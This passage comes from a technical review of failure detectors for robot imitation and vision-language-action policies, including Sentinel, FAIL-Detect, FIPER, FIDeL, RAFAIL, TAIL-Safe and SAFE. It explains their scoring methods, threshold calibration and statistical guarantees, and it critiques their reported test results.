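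The guarantee still holds when stops are late or erratic, as long as future stops are late or erratic in the same way. If everyone presses stop after the peg has snapped, the monitor learns to recognise snapped pegs and can meet its miss rate with alarms that come too late to help. If the timing is erratic, the stored states are scattered along the whole motion, so their nearest-neighbour distances grow. This increases r and causes more false alarms.

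For two labellers, Feldman and colleagues propose building a flagged region from each person's stops and checking whether it contains about 1 − ε of the other person's stops. If both regions pass, the engineer can pool the data. If not, the monitor can raise an alarm when a state lies in either region, which preserves the guaranteed miss rate for both people but causes more false alarms. With few stops, the check could miss moderate disagreement. At a target of 90%, for example, the share of 25 stops that falls inside the region typically varies by about six percentage points through chance alone. In each of their experiments with human labels, a single researcher did all the labelling, so they didn't test this procedure on people who disagree.

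## Alarms calibrated on successful runs alone, 2024–2025

Monitors built on stop signals or takeovers need examples of failure, and failures vary. For a single policy that places a square nut on a peg, Xu and colleagues show six kinds: the nut slips out of the gripper early or late, lands tilted upward, downward or only slightly, or never leaves the table. A classifier trained on slips may not recognize a tilted nut. They also cite a method in which a robot that reset itself took about 2,000 attempts and two hours to collect failures. Two hours is practical for one task, but an engineer would have to repeat the collection for every new task, and a robot that handles glasses can't collect failures by dropping them.

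Sentinel (2024) and FAIL-Detect (2025) set their thresholds from successful rollouts alone. These rollouts are easier to get because anyone who tests a policy before using it collects them anyway. Both systems monitor generative policies, whose predictions can differ even when nothing is wrong.

### How generative policies produce action chunks

To train a diffusion policy, the computer adds noise to a demonstrated action chunk, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy chunk and the observation O. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise bit by bit. Each step computes

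Aₖ₋₁ = α · [Aₖ − γ · ε(O, Aₖ, k) + fresh noise],

where ε is the network's prediction, and α and γ are numbers fixed in advance for each step. The countdown ends at A₀, the chunk for the robot to execute. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, used 100 noise levels in training but only ten steps at runtime, which took 0.1 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Over 15 tasks, their policies improved on earlier methods by 46.9% on average.

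Flow matching replaces the gradual removal of noise with a path from noise to action. In the form given in *GUARD* (2026), training pairs a noise sample a₀ with a demonstrated chunk a₁ and mixes them:

aₛ = (1 − s) · a₀ + s · a₁, with s between 0 and 1.

The network learns to predict the direction a₁ − a₀ from the mixture, the observation and s. To act, the policy starts from new noise and follows the predicted directions from s = 0 to s = 1.

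Suppose the demonstrations move the gripper one centimetre left (−1) or right (+1) equally often. Noise that starts at 0.3 should end near +1, and noise that starts at −0.8 should end near −1, so the policy can produce both movements, but it needs several small steps to do so. Training pairs noise with movements at random, so the best first prediction from pure noise points towards the average of all the demonstrated movements. A single full step would therefore end at 0, between the two.

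On Push-T, the policy trained by Chi and colleagues could go around the block on either side but kept to one side within each rollout. A policy that keeps changing sides is probably failing, and Sentinel's main score detects this kind of failure.

### Sentinel compares successive predictions

In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compare the overlapping predictions of successive action chunks. On Push-T, the policy predicts 16 actions and executes eight before predicting again. At step 0 it predicts actions for steps 0 to 15, and at step 8 for steps 8 to 23, so it predicts steps 8 to 15 twice. The two predictions should agree if the block has moved as it did in the demonstrations, but differ if it has slipped, because the policy then needs different actions.

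Two individual chunks can also differ because the policy happened to sample left once and right the next time. Sentinel therefore samples many chunks at every prediction, 256 on Push-T, and compares the whole batches over the steps they share. Agia and colleagues call this score STAC, for "statistical measures of temporal action consistency". One of its distance measures is the maximum mean discrepancy:

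D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 · E[k(a, b)].

Here a and a′ come from the old batch, b and b′ from the new one, and E means the average over pairs. The similarity k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/β) is 1 for identical actions and close to 0 for very different ones.

With β = 1 and movements of −1 or +1, the similarity of a left and a right movement is exp(−4) = 0.018. Three cases show how the distance behaves:

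- Both batches are half left and half right. All three averages are 0.509, so D = 0.509 + 0.509 − 1.018 = 0. The variance of the actions is 1, which would have set off an ensemble's alarm.
- The old batch is half left and half right, and the new one is all right. D = 0.509 + 1 − 1.018 = 0.49. This happens in good rollouts when the robot's position comes to favour one side.
- The old batch is all left and the new one all right. D = 1 + 1 − 0.037 = 1.96, although neither batch has any variance.

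STAC adds up these distances from the start of the rollout, so it also detects slight jitter that persists. Agia and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the final totals from 50 successful rollouts per simulated task. A sum of distances never decreases, so a rollout that ends below the threshold was below it throughout. The rank argument for peak scores therefore applies to the totals. (Estimates from a finite batch can dip below zero, which the proof doesn't consider.)

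The successful rollouts still need inspection. Agia and colleagues removed those with unacceptable behaviour such as jitter, and they warn against keeping a rollout in which the robot closes a box but damages its lids, because the damage would then count as normal. They also tried calibrating on the human demonstrations to avoid collecting rollouts, but false alarms increased significantly. The policy drifts into states that the demonstrators never visited, so even its successes look abnormal.

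The time between predictions also affects how many failures STAC detects. It caught 95% of Push-T failures when the robot executed eight actions before predicting again, but 61% when the robot executed two, because too little changes in two steps for the predictions to diverge.

### A second detector for steady failures

A robot may drop a cloth in the wrong place even though its predictions are consistent with one another. For such cases, Sentinel adds a vision-language model, a large pretrained network that answers questions about images. The model receives a video of the rollout so far at about one frame a second, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. Sentinel prompts it to write and answer its own questions about the video, assess the robot's progress and conclude with "ok" or "failure". The robot should stop if either detector raises an alarm.

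GPT-4o, one of the models used, took 14 seconds on average to reply. Agia and colleagues accept this delay because they regard steady failures as less urgent than erratic ones. That is reasonable for a misplaced cloth but not for an arm pressing steadily on a person's hand, which would also produce consistent predictions.

The tests covered two simulated tasks with a pair of mobile arms (closing a box and covering an object with a cloth) and one real task (pushing a chair under a table). Each cell in the results table lists the share of failures caught, followed by the share of successes left unflagged.

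| Test | STAC | Vision-language model | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close box, mostly erratic failures | 99% / 94% | 77% / 91% | 100% / 87% |
| Close box, mostly steady failures | 65% / 97% | 88% / 89% | 96% / 86% |
| Cover object, steady failures | 12% / 93% | 85% / 93% | 88% / 89% |
| Push chair (real robot) | 80% / 90% | 90% / 100% | 100% / 90% |

Agia and colleagues report that the two detectors together caught 18% more failures than either alone. In each of these tests, the gain over the better detector was smaller, between 1 and 10 percentage points. The main benefit is that the engineer doesn't have to know in advance which kind of failure will occur. But the combination also raised false alarms on 10–14% of successful rollouts.

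Performance depended heavily on which vision-language model was used. With the same basic prompt, GPT-4o left 91% of successes unflagged on the box but only 5% on the cloth, where it misread the videos. Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35% unflagged on the box and 84% on the cloth. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may vary less. The researchers used GPT-4o for one task and a majority vote over three Claude prompts for the other. Successful rollouts are enough to rule out a model that raises too many false alarms, but testing whether the remaining model detects failures requires failed rollouts. GPT-4o needed video in the box task, where it flagged every success when given only the latest image.

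The chair test included only ten successes and ten failures. Detecting all ten failures is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%. Calibration used ten other successful runs, too few to guarantee the intended 5% false alarm rate. Even setting the threshold at the highest total from those ten runs guarantees only an average false alarm rate of at most 1 in 11, or about 9%.

All these results come from recorded rollouts, so no alarm stopped a robot. Agia also points out that Sentinel detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them. In the box task, alarms in unfamiliar settings came on average about 14 seconds into the 24 allowed.

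### FAIL-Detect learns its scores from demonstrations

FAIL-Detect, built by Xu and colleagues, first trains a network on successful demonstrations to score the latest observations, the planned action chunk, or both. It then sets a threshold for each time step from the policy's own successful rollouts. This method works with any score, and Xu and colleagues compared nine. Most of them don't require sampling a batch of chunks, so they are much faster than STAC. In one test, their best score took 0.04 seconds per step, while STAC took 1.45.

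That score, logpZO, uses flow matching in reverse, from observations to noise. The observation O is a list of numbers made up of image features from the policy's encoder and the positions of the robot's joints and grippers. Training mixes O with random noise Z,

O[s] = O + s · (Z − O),

and a network f learns to predict the direction Z − O. While the robot works, the computer takes one full step from the current observation and uses the squared length of the result as the score:

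Z_O = O + f(O, 0), score = ‖Z_O‖².

Familiar observations should end up near the centre of the noise distribution and strange ones far from it, where the probability is low. The log-probability of a point under standard normal noise is a constant minus half its squared distance from the centre, which explains the name.

Suppose an observation has only two numbers. For a familiar observation, O = (1.0, −0.5), the network outputs (−0.9, 0.3), so Z_O is (0.1, −0.2) and the score is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. For an unfamiliar one, O = (3.0, 2.0), the network has to extrapolate and outputs (−1.2, −0.4), so Z_O is (1.8, 1.6) and the score is 3.24 + 2.56 = 5.80. With a threshold of 2, only the unfamiliar observation sets off the alarm.

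After a single step, the Z_O of a familiar observation should be close to zero, rather than close to a random sample of noise as Xu and colleagues describe it. An observation with no noise mixed in contains no information about the noise it was paired with in training, so the network's best prediction is the average noise, which is zero, minus the observation. Adding that prediction to the observation gives zero. In effect, logpZO measures how badly the network predicts −O, an error that should be small where it had training data. The score could fail if the network learned to reverse the sign of any input, because every observation would then look familiar, much as some autoencoders can reconstruct data far outside their training range. The test results suggest that this didn't happen to any great extent.

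Random network distillation also uses a prediction error but has a less predictable target. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced it to help learning agents find situations they hadn't yet explored. One network, the target g, has random weights that never change. A second network, the predictor f, learns to reproduce the target's output on the training data. FAIL-Detect gives both networks the observation O and the action chunk A, and the score is

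‖g(A, O) − f(A, O)‖².

The target's output has no meaning, but the predictor can match it only on inputs similar to its training data. If the target outputs (0.4, −1.0) and the predictor outputs (0.5, −0.9), the score is 0.02. The 2018 paper demonstrates this with predictors trained on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying amounts of another digit. The more examples of the other digit a predictor was trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit. The paper also raises the objection that a sufficiently powerful training method might find a predictor that matches the target everywhere, and then nothing would look new.

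The other scores were:

- lopO, which uses the same kind of flow network as logpZO to estimate the probability of the observation itself, a harder calculation when observations contain hundreds of numbers.
- NatPN and DER, which train a network to output a distribution over possible distributions, in order to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.
- CFM, which measures how much the path from an observation to noise curves, since training makes it straight for familiar observations.
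- SPARC, which measures how smooth the planned movement is.
- STAC and PCA-kmeans (distance to the nearest cluster of training images), included as existing methods for comparison.

### A threshold that changes with time

STAC's fixed threshold is close to the largest total that a successful rollout accumulates over its whole length, so when a rollout fails early, its total may take a long time to reach the threshold. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, successful rollouts of the nut task lasted 151 steps on average, but STAC's alarms came after 352. Long rollouts can also exceed the threshold merely because their totals have had more time to grow.

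FAIL-Detect instead uses a band, a method that Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, developed for predicting whole curves. The computer splits the successful rollouts into two groups. The first group gives the average score μₜ at each time step t and a scale s(t), which can be larger at steps where normal scores vary more. For each rollout j in the second group, the computer finds the largest scaled excess over the average:

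Dⱼ = the maximum over t of (scoreⱼ(t) − μₜ) / s(t).

(The printed formula has the sign reversed, which would suit a lower limit instead of an upper one.) A high quantile of these excesses, h, sets the width of the band, and the threshold at time t is

μₜ + hₜ, where hₜ = h · s(t).

Suppose successful rollouts have an average score of 2 with a scale of 0.5 while the arm approaches the peg, and an average of 6 with a scale of 2 during insertion. If h is 1.6, the threshold is 2.8 during the approach and 9.2 during insertion, so a score of 5 sets off the alarm only during the approach.

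Each rollout again contributes a single number, its largest excess, so the rank argument limits false alarms over the whole rollout.

When Xu and colleagues gave STAC a band of this kind, its alarms on the nut task came at step 119 on average, instead of step 352. Alarms came earlier in all eight simulated settings, but accuracy, as weighted in the paper, fell in three of them.

A time-varying band depends on each time step falling at roughly the same stage of the task in every rollout. If the robot pauses to realign a peg, it may still be approaching at a step where the threshold is set for insertion. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) returns to a constant threshold because unfamiliar conditions can change the robot's speed.

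### Tests in simulation and on a two-armed robot

The four simulated tasks were placing a square nut on a rod, moving a can into a bin, passing a hammer between two arms and assembling a frame to hang a tool on. Xu and colleagues created unfamiliar conditions by raising the camera ten centimetres during the rollout, as if someone had bumped it. They used up to 2,000 test rollouts per setting. On a real two-armed robot, they tested folding a towel and wiping up a spill, with at most 50 rollouts per setting. The unfamiliar conditions there were a person pulling on the towel, a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, and a green cleaning towel instead of the white and grey ones used in training.

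The best balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages appear to include only the best score in each setting, which an engineer without failure data couldn't identify beforehand. A monitor that catches 80% of failures but also flags 30% of successes has a balanced accuracy of 75%.

No score was best everywhere, but logpZO ranked among the top three most often, in 11 of 16 simulated comparisons, followed by random network distillation with 10 and STAC with 9. The comparisons aren't independent, because each of the eight settings counts twice, once for balanced accuracy and once for a weighted accuracy. The weighted accuracy is also odd because, as printed, it multiplies the share of failures caught by the policy's success rate. On the can task, where the success rate is 98%, an alarm that sounded in every rollout would score 0.98. Random network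 distillation did better at balancing caught failures against false alarms.

The comparison with Sentinel is only partial. Xu and colleagues left out Sentinel's vision-language model because it is slow, and took STAC's settings from Push-T. STAC was too slow for the real robot, so they didn't run it there.

In simulation, bands calibrated under normal conditions still worked after the camera moved, but on the real robot they often didn't. In some unfamiliar settings, some scores flagged nearly every successful rollout. With the crumpled towel, 58% of rollouts succeeded, so a monitor that flagged every rollout would have been wrong in 58% of its alarms. Xu and colleagues observed that successes in unfamiliar settings were often slow or jerky and suggested that some of them should perhaps count as failures. That may be fair when a robot folds a towel badly, but redefining failure after the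 test also makes the monitor look better.

Their other remedy was to calibrate a separate band on successes from each unfamiliar setting. This generally helped, but it requires knowing about the change in advance. An engineer who expects green towels can collect successful rollouts with them, but cannot do the same for an object nobody has thought of.

The width of each band on the real robot also depended on only 12 to 23 successful rollouts, and guaranteeing a 5% false alarm rate takes at least 19. With 12, even setting the width by the largest excess only limits the average false alarm rate to 1 in 13, or 7.7%. The surgical-robot tests in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* later used exactly 19 successes per task. Varying the error level α between 0.01 and 0.1 changed little on the real robot, because with so few rollouts the threshold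 often stayed at the same one.

Many alarms coincided with visible mistakes. The logpZO score jumped when the nut slipped out of the gripper, when the hammer fell between the two arms and when a fold failed. But Xu and colleagues found that the learned scores sometimes depended more on simple information about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open or closed, than on the camera images. Dropping an object can let the fingers close further than usual, so the joint sensors alone might reveal it. A nut left slightly tilted on the peg after a normal release, or a hand near the robot, would not show up in those readings. A monitor that mainly follows the gripper could therefore do well in tests with many dropped objects but miss problems visible only to the camera.

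### A guarantee for familiar successes only

Sentinel's STAC and FAIL-Detect both come with a guarantee of the form

P(alarm at any time | the rollout succeeds under familiar conditions) ≤ α.

Like any threshold set from successes, STAC's gives no guarantee about rollouts that fail. On the cloth task, STAC left 93% of successes unflagged, close to the intended 95%, but missed 88% of failures because those failures didn't raise its score.

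The rank argument holds only under familiar conditions. A new object or a moved camera breaks it, which is when a monitor is most needed. Agia and colleagues say explicitly that their method does not guarantee an alarm when the policy fails in an unfamiliar scene, or silence when it succeeds there.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 76 of 80 attempts in familiar conditions and 12 of 20 in unfamiliar ones. A 5% limit allows about four false alarms among the 76 familiar successes. If the monitor also flags all 12 unfamiliar successes, as nearly happened on the towel robot, there are 16 false alarms among 88 successes. The guarantee still holds for the familiar rollouts, but the operator sees a false-alarm rate of 18%, more than three times the limit.

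*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), whose monitor is also calibrated on normal runs alone, lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behavior as reasons why calibration guarantees don't strictly hold in use. A slowly loosening joint, for example, could raise the scores of good rollouts over several weeks until false alarms become routine. An operator would notice that, but might not notice a drift that lowers the scores and makes failures harder to detect. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the error level while the robot works. That would require knowing which alarms had been false, so someone would again have to label the robot's rollouts.

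## Telling failure from harmless novelty, 2025–2026

In some unfamiliar settings, several of FAIL-Detect's scores flagged nearly every successful rollout on the real robot as a failure. They detected that the scene had changed, but an operator needs to know whether the task will fail. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, by Römer, Kobras and colleagues, defines the problem precisely by sorting rollouts by whether they succeeded and whether the conditions were familiar. A useful score must be higher for failures in familiar conditions than for successes in unfamiliar ones.

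Suppose a novelty score is 1 when a robot inserts a peg on the usual grey mat and 2 when it fails there. On a red mat, the score is 5 for a success and 6 for a failure. No single threshold can separate the failures from the successes. A threshold of 1.5 catches the failures on both mats but also flags every success on the red mat, while a threshold of 5.5 doesn't flag those successes but misses every failure on the grey mat.

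FIPER, a monitor built by Römer and colleagues, separately measures novelty and the policy's uncertainty about how to act. It raises an alarm only when both are high, so a harmless change such as a red mat should not stop the robot if the policy's uncertainty stays low. Like FAIL-Detect, FIPER needs only successful rollouts.

### Novelty and indecision

FIPER measures novelty with random network distillation, one of the scores that FAIL-Detect compared. Its input is the policy's latent representation of the observation, a list of 64 to 512 numbers. The policy's encoder has learned to keep what matters for choosing actions, so it should ignore much of the harmless variation in the scene. Raw images worked significantly worse as input. However, the encoder may also ignore a hand, a risk known as feature collapse.

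To measure indecision, FIPER samples between 30 and 256 action chunks from the policy for the same observation. It converts them to positions of the gripper and, for each future time step, divides the space the positions cover into small cells. If a share p_c of the positions falls into cell c, the entropy at that step is

E = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

The action-chunk entropy is the sum of E over all steps in the chunk. It is low when the positions fall in a few cells and high when they fall in many, regardless of how far apart the cells are.

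Suppose the policy proposes eight sideways movements for one step, and each cell is 0.2 centimetres wide:

- **Two sharp options.** Four proposals are −1 centimetre and four are +1. The variance is 1. Two cells hold half the proposals each, so the entropy is 1 bit.
- **Real indecision.** The proposals are −0.8, −0.55, −0.35, −0.1, 0.1, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.8 centimetres. The variance is only 0.27, but each proposal has a cell to itself, so the entropy is 3 bits.

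Variance makes the policy with two good grasps look more uncertain than the undecided one, but entropy ranks them correctly. Sentinel's consistency score, STAC, also has trouble with two good grasps because successive predictions differ when the robot commits to one. On the three simulated tasks described below, STAC caught fewer than half of the failures, while entropy alone caught 76–99%.

Treating each time step separately keeps the number of samples manageable, but it discards the links between steps. If half the chunks go left throughout and half go right, every step has an entropy of 1 bit. The same is true if each chunk jumps from side to side, as long as half of them are on each side at every step. Entropy also can't reveal a policy that is confidently wrong, since all its proposals fall into the same cell.

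FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window of recent predictions, so one strange image doesn't stop the robot. The best-performing version used windows of 25 and 50 predictions. Römer and colleagues argue that a sum over the whole rollout, as in STAC, detects failures mainly because failed rollouts last longer. But the longest Push-T rollout had 38 predictions and the longest chair-pushing rollout had 22, so a window of 50 also covers the whole rollout on these tasks.

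### Five tasks and two ways to combine the scores

The simulated tasks were pushing two blocks into boxes of matching colour, stacking blocks and Push-T. The stacking policy had learned to stack three blocks, but a test rollout counted as a success once one block was in the target area. The real tasks were folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table. Changes to the size or position of objects made many test rollouts unfamiliar. One change, turning the rope about its own axis, altered how the rope bent, but the difference became visible only after the robot had put one end down.

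| Task | Test rollouts | Failures flagged | Successes left unflagged | First alarm, as a share of the maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 400 | 75% | 57% | 32% |
| Stacking blocks | 800 | 84% | 62% | 28% |
| Push-T | 300 | 98% | 44% | 32% |
| Folding a pretzel (real) | 20 | 100% | 70% | 33% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 20 | 100% | 93% | 27% |

On average, FIPER flagged 91% of failures and left 65% of successes unflagged, for a balanced accuracy of 0.78. The best earlier method, logpZO, reached 0.69, and entropy alone 0.74. These averages weight each task equally, although the two real tasks had only 20 test rollouts each. On the three simulated tasks, FIPER's balanced accuracy averaged 0.70.

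When either score could trigger the alarm, the monitor caught every failure but also flagged 95% of successes. With these thresholds, the monitor must therefore require both scores to trigger the alarm. Römer and colleagues conclude that most failures involve both unfamiliar observations and high entropy. This finding may depend on how they produced the failures, since changing the objects makes failed rollouts unfamiliar by design.

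### The threshold without a guarantee

FIPER's thresholds come from 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and ten for each real one. Römer and colleagues compared three kinds: a constant threshold, a band like FAIL-Detect's, and a simpler threshold set at a high quantile of the successful rollouts' scores at each time step. They proved that the first two limit false alarms over a whole familiar rollout. This limit also holds for the combined alarm, because it can't sound more often than either of its parts.

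The figures above come from the third kind, which has no such guarantee. If a score has a 5% chance of exceeding its threshold at each step, and the steps are independent, a rollout of 50 steps has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. The real chance is lower because successive sums overlap and both scores must be high at the same time, but it can still exceed 5% per rollout.

| Threshold, with both scores required | Failures flagged | Successes left unflagged | First alarm |
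|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile at each step (no guarantee) | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Band (guarantee for familiar successes) | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Constant (guarantee for familiar successes) | 59% | 87% | 45% |

The band matches the quantile threshold's balanced accuracy with less than half the false alarms, but it misses more failures and reacts later. Römer and colleagues preferred the quantile threshold because they chose settings by a measure that rewards early alarms. They chose these settings on the test rollouts, as Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *EgoOddball*, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

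Even the band flagged 16% of successes, although its error levels ranged from 1% to 10%. Many of these successes were in unfamiliar conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The researchers also used the same rollouts to train the novelty score and set the thresholds, although the proof requires separate ones. A network usually fits its own training data better than new data, so the novelty threshold could be too low.

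### Five true alarms and thirty-three false ones

Balanced accuracy gives failures and successes equal weight, but a robot in use should mostly succeed. Suppose 5 of 100 runs fail. At FIPER's average rates, the monitor flags 0.91 × 5 ≈ 5 failures and 0.35 × 95 ≈ 33 successes, so only about one alarm in eight is true. The band would give about 4 true alarms and 15 false ones.

This calculation may be too pessimistic for a robot in stable surroundings, because three-quarters of the test rollouts for sorting and stacking, and all of the real ones, were unfamiliar. But such a robot may also fail in ways that neither score detects.

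Whether 33 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. If the robot only pauses for a second and looks again, they waste little time. If a person has to walk over each time, they may soon start ignoring the alarms. Römer and colleagues themselves say that the accuracy may be too low for an assembly line, where missed failures and false alarms are both expensive.

### Asking what the anomaly means

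FIDeL, the system in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, uses a vision-language model to tell harmless novelties, such as a fly on the table, from failures, such as a spilled cup. FIDeL works in three steps.

1. **Score the image.** A pretrained network turns each patch of the camera image into a list of features. The computer finds the cheapest way to match these patches to the patches of a typical demonstration at each stage of the task, a calculation known as optimal transport. The lowest total cost is the anomaly score.
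2. **Apply a threshold.** Each patch has its own limit, set from demonstrations by conformal prediction. The system reports an anomaly when more than a chosen share of patches exceed their limits.
3. **Filter by meaning.** The language model, Qwen 2.5, gets a description of the task, the matching demonstration image, the current image and a heat map of the strangest patches. It then classifies the anomaly as harmless or as a failure.

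A pause can misalign FAIL-Detect's band with the robot's progress, but not FIDeL's threshold, because FIDeL matches each image to the most similar stage. This matching can also make the score miss steps done in the wrong order. If a robot presses the right buttons in the wrong sequence, each image may still match some moment of a good demonstration.

The tests used BotFails, a new collection of ten household and industrial tasks in which a person steered the robot through normal runs, harmless anomalies and failures, and a soldering task performed by a learned policy. Before any filtering, the anomaly score reached an AUROC of 0.705 on BotFails and 0.867 on soldering, compared with 0.652 and 0.826 for logpZO. When harmless anomalies were counted as normal, the share of normal soldering images left unflagged fell by 23 percentage points. The language model reversed much of this drop, and the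 full system flagged 85.8% of failure images and left 74.8% of the others unflagged.

These rates are per image, so they are not comparable with FIPER's per-rollout rates. If the system wrongly flags a quarter of normal images and those errors are spread evenly, nearly every successful rollout will contain a false alarm. The filter also dismissed a few real failures, and each call to the language model takes time. The filter checks whether the task is in danger, so it might dismiss a person standing within reach of the arm.

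### Watching the relations between objects

*RAFAIL* uses a vision-language model to compare short clips from the demonstrations and pick the one in which a given pair of objects matters more. While the robot approaches a cup, for example, the relation between gripper and cup matters most. Later, when the robot pours from the cup into a bowl, the relation between cup and bowl becomes more important. The policy learns to predict this importance, along with task progress, so the vision-language model isn't needed at runtime.

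The monitor represents each pair of objects by their three-dimensional shapes and positions, and uses random network distillation to score how unusual that arrangement is at the current stage. It raises an alarm only if the score exceeds its threshold and the pair's predicted importance exceeds 0.5. A strange object in the background should have no effect, since it belongs to no important pair.

The researchers tested RAFAIL on 178 runs of a real robot that placed an object in a bowl, set a fallen cup upright or poured a ball from a cup. It flagged 58.5% of the 135 failures and 11.6% of the 43 successes. Without the importance rule, it flagged 85.9% of failures but also 69.8% of successes. If a robot failed in 5 of 100 runs, RAFAIL with the rule would raise about 3 true alarms and 11 false ones. The number of false alarms is uncertain, because 5 flagged successes out of 43 are compatible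 with a true rate from about 4% to 25%.

FIPER did poorly on the same test, catching only 4–10% of failures with a balanced accuracy of 52–53%. The entropy score alone caught 46.7%, with a balanced accuracy of 65.2%. In the version that averaged the image features, the novelty score alone caught 37.8% of failures, but the two scores combined caught only 4.4%. If the two alarms had been independent, about 18% of failures would have set off both at some point. But FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are high at the same moment, so it misses failures that raise them at different times.

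The comparison may not have used the best version of FIPER for the policy tested. That policy has no single latent representation of the scene, so the researchers had to build one by averaging or taking maxima over many features. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that failures generally show up as novelty and indecision together.

RAFAIL also identifies the pair of objects that triggered an alarm. The identified pair matched a person's judgment in 93.3% of detected failures in the placing task and in 68–69% in the other two tasks. If the pair is the gripper and the cup, for example, an operator could check the grip first. However, the monitor only considers pairs of objects found in the successful demonstrations, so no pair includes a hand that enters the workspace.

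FIDeL's developers have since moved to tracking objects as well. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) describes FIDeL as highly sensitive to visual clutter and FIPER's both-scores rule as brittle. Its new score compares each object's path with the nearest demonstrated path and checks whether the objects move together as usual. The reported Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, was 0.68 on four BotFails tasks and 0.64 on two new ones, while the strongest earlier method reached 0.22 and 0.33. The evaluation excludes the BotFails tasks with liquids or soft materials because the method tracks separate, rigid objects.

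### Failures in familiar conditions

Removing harmless novelty reduces false alarms but doesn't help detect failures in which nothing looks new. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) observe that policies often fail even within their training distribution because small errors add up. They trained five copies of a policy for picking up a piece of candy and measured how much the copies disagreed. As a signal of failure, this disagreement had an AUROC of 0.525, almost chance, because the copies tended to agree on the same wrong action. Action-chunk entropy wouldn't help with the policies they study either, because these are deterministic and repeated samples from one policy are identical.

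TAIL-Safe learns from failures instead, but it collects them in simulation. A technique called Gaussian splatting builds a realistic three-dimensional copy of the workspace from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. The policy makes about 500 attempts per task in this copy, with objects shifted by up to five centimetres or turned by up to 30 degrees and with noise added. About 40% of the attempts fail.

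For each state and action, the system computes three scores: whether the object is in the camera's view, whether the scene resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A small network weights them by the stage of the task, because the gripper has to block the camera's view during a grasp. The weighted sum minus a threshold gives a margin h, which is positive when the situation looks good. A second network, Q, learns to predict the lowest margin still to come:

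Q(now) = min(h(now), 0.99 · Q(next)).

If the margins in the next three steps will be 0.6, 0.4 and −0.3, Q should already be about −0.3 at the first step. When Q is negative, the system adjusts the proposed action in small increments, in the direction that raises Q, until Q is positive or ten attempts have failed.

With objects displaced in this way, the plain policy succeeded in 20–25% of rollouts on two tasks (picking up candy and placing an object in a bowl). With TAIL-Safe, it succeeded in all 200 simulated and 50 real rollouts of each task. The effect is large, but 50 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

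The evidence for the alarm itself is weaker. The network that weights the three scores reached 99.3% accuracy on 270 rollouts, but these seem to be the rollouts it was trained on, since the training and evaluation sets both contain 152 safe and 118 unsafe ones. The paper also gives two warning times, 410 milliseconds and 23 milliseconds before failure. The robot acts every 50 milliseconds, so the shorter one would leave no time for another action.

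The training targets also make early warnings hard to interpret. According to the paper's appendix, the last step of a failed rollout gets a target of −1, and the formula carries this value back to earlier steps. The first step of a failed 95-step rollout therefore has a target of about −0.39, whether or not anything has gone wrong yet. As a result, Q may partly learn to recognize starting positions from which the policy usually fails. This is useful when an object is displaced, but less so when a grip slips halfway through.

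In their conference abstract, Ahmed and Begum describe a set of states from which the policy "is guaranteed to succeed". In the full paper, they claim only that it succeeds "empirically", as long as objects stay within the tested range of positions and angles. Beyond that range, the predictions become unreliable. The simulated copy also doesn't reproduce contact forces, and it predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed on the real robot.

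## Detectors trained on labelled outcomes of large pretrained policies, 2025–2026

TAIL-Safe, like most earlier monitors, must be set up again for every new task. This is impractical for a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single policy that follows written instructions such as "put the carrot in the bowl". Developers take a network already trained on internet images and text and train it further on robot demonstrations of many tasks. The resulting policy maps camera images, an instruction and the robot's state to actions. A user can type an instruction that nobody has tested, so there may be no rollouts from which to calibrate a monitor.

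Monitors are also needed most when the robot is given new instructions. In evaluations cited in *SAFE*, VLAs succeeded 80–90% of the time on tasks from their training and 30–60% of the time on new ones. An alarm for unfamiliar scenes would be of little use on new tasks, because they are unfamiliar even when the robot does them well.

The way a VLA produces actions limits which scores can monitor it. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time as tokens (discrete symbols, like the word pieces of a language model). Another VLA, π0, generates chunks of actions by flow matching, and π0-FAST outputs compressed chunks as tokens. Sentinel's consistency score, STAC, compares overlapping chunks, so it can't be used with OpenVLA. Scores that need many samples also slow the policy down. Drawing ten chunks instead of one made π0 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

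### One failure score for many tasks

SAFE is a detector trained on successes and failures from many tasks at once. Its input is the VLA's last-layer features, the numbers that the VLA then converts into an action. The idea came from plotting these features for π0-FAST on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long household tasks in simulation. When π0-FAST was failing, its features moved into the same region whatever the task. This pattern may reflect the policy as much as failure in general, because π0-FAST mostly failed there in one way, with its actions becoming unstable and the arm swinging out of the camera's view.

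Each training rollout has a single label, success or failure. A small network g turns the features eₜ at each step into a number, the function σ squeezes that number to between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ)).

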